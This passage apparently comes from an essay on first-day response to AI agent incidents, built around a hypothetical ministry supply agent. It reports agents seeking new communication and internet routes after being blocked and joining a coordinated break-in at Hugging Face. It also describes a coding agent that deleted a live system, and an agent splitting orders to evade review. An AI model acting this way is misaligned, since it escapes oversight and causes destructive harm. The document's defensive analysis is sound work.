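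The agents found new ways to get communication and internet access, which is evidence against a fixed routine that relied on one vulnerability. It is weaker evidence of a persistent aim, because the agents that found the new routes were fresh runs and had not been blocked partway through their work. OpenAI had also trained the research model while the earlier message board and internet access were available, so looking for them may have been a trained habit.

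Nobody at OpenAI was watching for this result. The people in charge of incident response had not realized that the message board was significant, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on July 19. If the team had predicted on July 6 that the agents would look for another way to communicate, and assigned someone to check for one, it might have noticed the new board before the break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11.

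### Systems that people cannot do without

Some AI systems do work that cannot stop for even a day, and people tend to depend on them more over time. Bollinger and colleagues report that as agents prove useful, people review their outputs less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. By the time the supply agent fails, the ministry may have few people left who can allocate supplies by hand.

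The ministry then has to reduce the agent's authority while keeping the service running. It could let an order through automatically if the hospital's total for the day stays within 20% of its recent daily use, and send every other order to a person. Suppose the agent places 1,000 orders a day and 950 pass this check. Five officials would each review ten of the remaining orders. They should also check a random sample of the 950 that passed, because an agent can do harm with orders within the limit.

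Operators may need to hold only irreversible actions for approval. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was given a routine bug fix in December 2025. It decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, and doing so caused a 13-hour outage. Requiring approval for deletions would probably have prevented this while letting the agent continue its other work.

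A power grid is harder, because supply and demand must match from second to second, so nobody can approve each adjustment. The operator can limit the agent to actions that engineers know to be safe and keep emergency protection on equipment the agent can't reach. If the agent tries to go beyond those limits, an older control program can take over. Tests that add obstacles or change the agent's inputs should take place only in a simulator, since a surprising response on the live grid could black out a city.

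If the ministry has staff to take over only some regions, it can learn more by choosing them at random. Suppose it moves six of twelve regions to manual allocation for a day. If the surplus shipments stop in those six and continue in the others, the agent is very likely the cause. If they continue in all twelve, the cause may be something human planners also rely on, such as faulty demand figures. Regions where patients are in immediate danger should get human planners first and stay out of the random draw.

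### What a crisis does to the evidence

The usual baseline doesn't apply during an epidemic, so investigators need one that faces the same crisis, such as a human planner who receives the same inputs as the agent. Knight's seven working servers provided such a baseline until the company changed them.

Several inputs may also change at once. Suppose that in the week the agent began overfilling X, case counts tripled, a road closed and X installed new logging software. These three changes have eight possible combinations, but the log covers only two, the week before with none and the week with all three. The log alone can't show which change mattered. Investigators can run the other six combinations on isolated copies.

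#### Copies that fail together

Suppose the ministry runs 100 copies of the agent, one in each district, and 60 of them overfill a warehouse. The copies share a model and perhaps a data feed, so a single error could affect many of them, and the 60 cases may be weaker evidence than 60 independent ones would be.

The effective sample size is the number of independent copies that would give an equally precise average:

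Effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of copies and r is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always do the same thing. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each copy's result has variance v, the average of n independent results has variance v/n. When every pair has correlation r, the variance of the average rises to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Dividing v by this variance gives the effective sample size.

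With 100 copies and a correlation of 0.3, the calculation is

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100 / 30.7 ≈ 3.3

so the 100 copies are worth about three independent ones.

| Correlation | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding more copies soon stops helping, because the effective sample size can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between copies. If the ministry estimates from its 100 districts that the agent overfills a warehouse 60% of the time, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for independent copies but about 27 points when r is 0.3.

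The Hugging Face attack shows how copies can influence one another. About 700 agents took part, and they communicated through the message board. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents' runs at random and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. The attack therefore involved far fewer than 700 independent decisions, although nobody seems to have estimated the correlation between agents' decisions.

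The right correction depends on what investigators want to know. If they replay one saved situation 100 times with fresh random choices, they have 100 independent observations of what the agent does in that situation. But the replays are much weaker evidence of what it would do in other districts, because they all start from the same inputs. Ten replays in each of ten districts would be better evidence of that.

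If copies that share a data feed fail together even though they run on different models, the feed is a likely cause. If copies of one model fail on several unrelated feeds, the model is more likely to be at fault.

### What the diagnosis decides

Once the immediate harm has stopped, the diagnosis determines how the agent is repaired, when it can return to service, and what happens to other systems that share its model, code or data.

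| Diagnosis | Repair | When to restore the agent | Sister systems to stop or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Average several drafts, or have a person check them | Errors in replays are rare enough for the number of orders it places | Systems using the same model for similarly long tasks |
| Stuck rule | Remove the rule | An isolated copy handles the failed case correctly | Every system with the same code |
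| Confusion | Correct the data or instruction | Copies behave well with the correction, and someone is checking the source | Every system that uses the same data or instruction |
| Assigned task by unacceptable means | Restrict permissions and provide an acceptable way to give up | Copies stop or ask for help when they cannot finish | Systems using the same model for tasks they may be unable to finish |
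| Unintended goal | Retrain or replace the model | Copies of the new version do not look for other routes to the old outcome | Every system built on the same trained model |

The last row is the most disruptive because it includes sister systems that appear to work. A bed-allocation agent built on the same model might look fine only because it has not yet faced a situation where the unintended goal and the intended one call for different actions. Stopping all these systems at once could do more harm than the original fault, so the ministry might begin by requiring approval for their riskiest actions while it tests copies of each system.

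Knight had already repaired a problem too narrowly. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally generated prices from test data, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

The ministry will sometimes have to act before it can choose between two diagnoses. In the earlier example, the evidence left confusion and an unintended goal about equally likely. The ministry could correct the case counts and also require approval for large shipments to any site that logs goods on dispatch. These measures cost less than replacing the model and would provide some protection under either explanation.

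*If we had a misalignment warning shot* likewise argues that there are many options between doing nothing and ending deployment. After an incident, a company might monitor the system more closely, even if that makes it less useful, or give its safety team more staff and computing power.

### What incident plans and proposals provide

Recent proposals for handling AI incidents say more about what to record and what to investigate afterward than about the first few hours.

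Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from fields such as aviation that trace an accident through a chain of causes. They distinguish between system factors, which come from a system's development, contextual factors, which come from its surroundings, and cognitive errors in how it understands, decides or acts. For the supply agent, a system factor might be training that rewarded recorded deliveries, a contextual factor might be X's logging software, and a cognitive error might be misreading the Friday deadline. An unintended goal learned in training would be mainly a system factor, although the harm might appear only in a particular context.

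Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about tools for investigators. These records would make most of the tests in this section possible, but an operator would still have to decide which to run first. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for root-cause analysis after incidents. Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not yet explained how to do this analysis or what information to use.

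METR's July proposal for independent investigations is more specific, but a full investigation would be too slow for the first day. Checking a company's monitoring also takes time. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. That work has to happen before a crisis to help with the first day's decisions.

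When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the Hugging Face incident on July 21, it promised a technical report in the following weeks. The report's plan covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, and includes a more centralized response process. OpenAI says it is still separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and evaluation. That review is important because the June 27 decision to let the agents continue was a response to such an incident.

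Bollinger and colleagues argue that existing governance frameworks are not designed for a loss of control. Some assume that regulators can foresee the harm, some depend on voluntary compliance, and others rely on learning from deployment, which may come too late if the damage is irreversible. They propose an international monitoring body that is independent of AI developers and works with government AI safety institutes. Such a body could warn the ministry that similar agents were failing elsewhere. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge, however, that nobody has tested their methods on a confirmed loss of control.

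An operator needs its own short plan. It should name the person who can suspend the agent, the people who will take over its urgent work, and the developer's emergency contact. It should also set how long someone will watch the agent after each containment step.

### A first-day sequence for the supply agent

The ministry needs two teams, one to keep hospitals supplied and one to investigate. The schedule below assumes that the investigators have a working copy of the agent.

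| Time since discovery | What the ministry does | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| First 15 minutes | Holds unusual orders for approval without restarting the agent, and asks hospitals about urgent shortages | Which shipments must leave immediately |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | Saves the agent's records and current state, and writes down the rival explanations and their predictions | Which tests would separate the leading explanations |
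| 1 to 2 hours | Reads the agent's responses to earlier corrections, and compares copies in other districts | Whether to hold unusual orders there too |
| 2 to 3 hours | Tells the live agent that X is full and hospitals with shortages come first, then logs its next 20 draft orders | Whether confusion about the instructions is still plausible |
| 3 to 8 hours | Replays the original situation 60 times | Whether random error is still plausible as the main cause |
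| 8 to 14 hours | Runs 50 copies with current case counts and 50 with X logging goods on arrival | Whether old data or the recorded delivery rate attracts the shipments |
| 14 to 20 hours | Closes X in 60 copies and leaves several substitutes open | Whether the agent looks for another route, and to what outcome |
| 20 to 24 hours | Compares the results with the written predictions | What authority to restore, and which other operators to warn |

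Someone should watch the live agent's draft orders throughout the day, because its response to the hold is also a test. If it starts splitting shipments to avoid review, the ministry should immediately hold every order, even if the replays haven't finished.

If the developer can't provide a working copy on the first day, the ministry won't be able to run the tests planned for hours 3 to 20. It can still hold unusual orders, compare districts and record what the agent tries to do. It should keep requiring approval until the remaining tests are complete, even if the agent's orders look normal by the evening.
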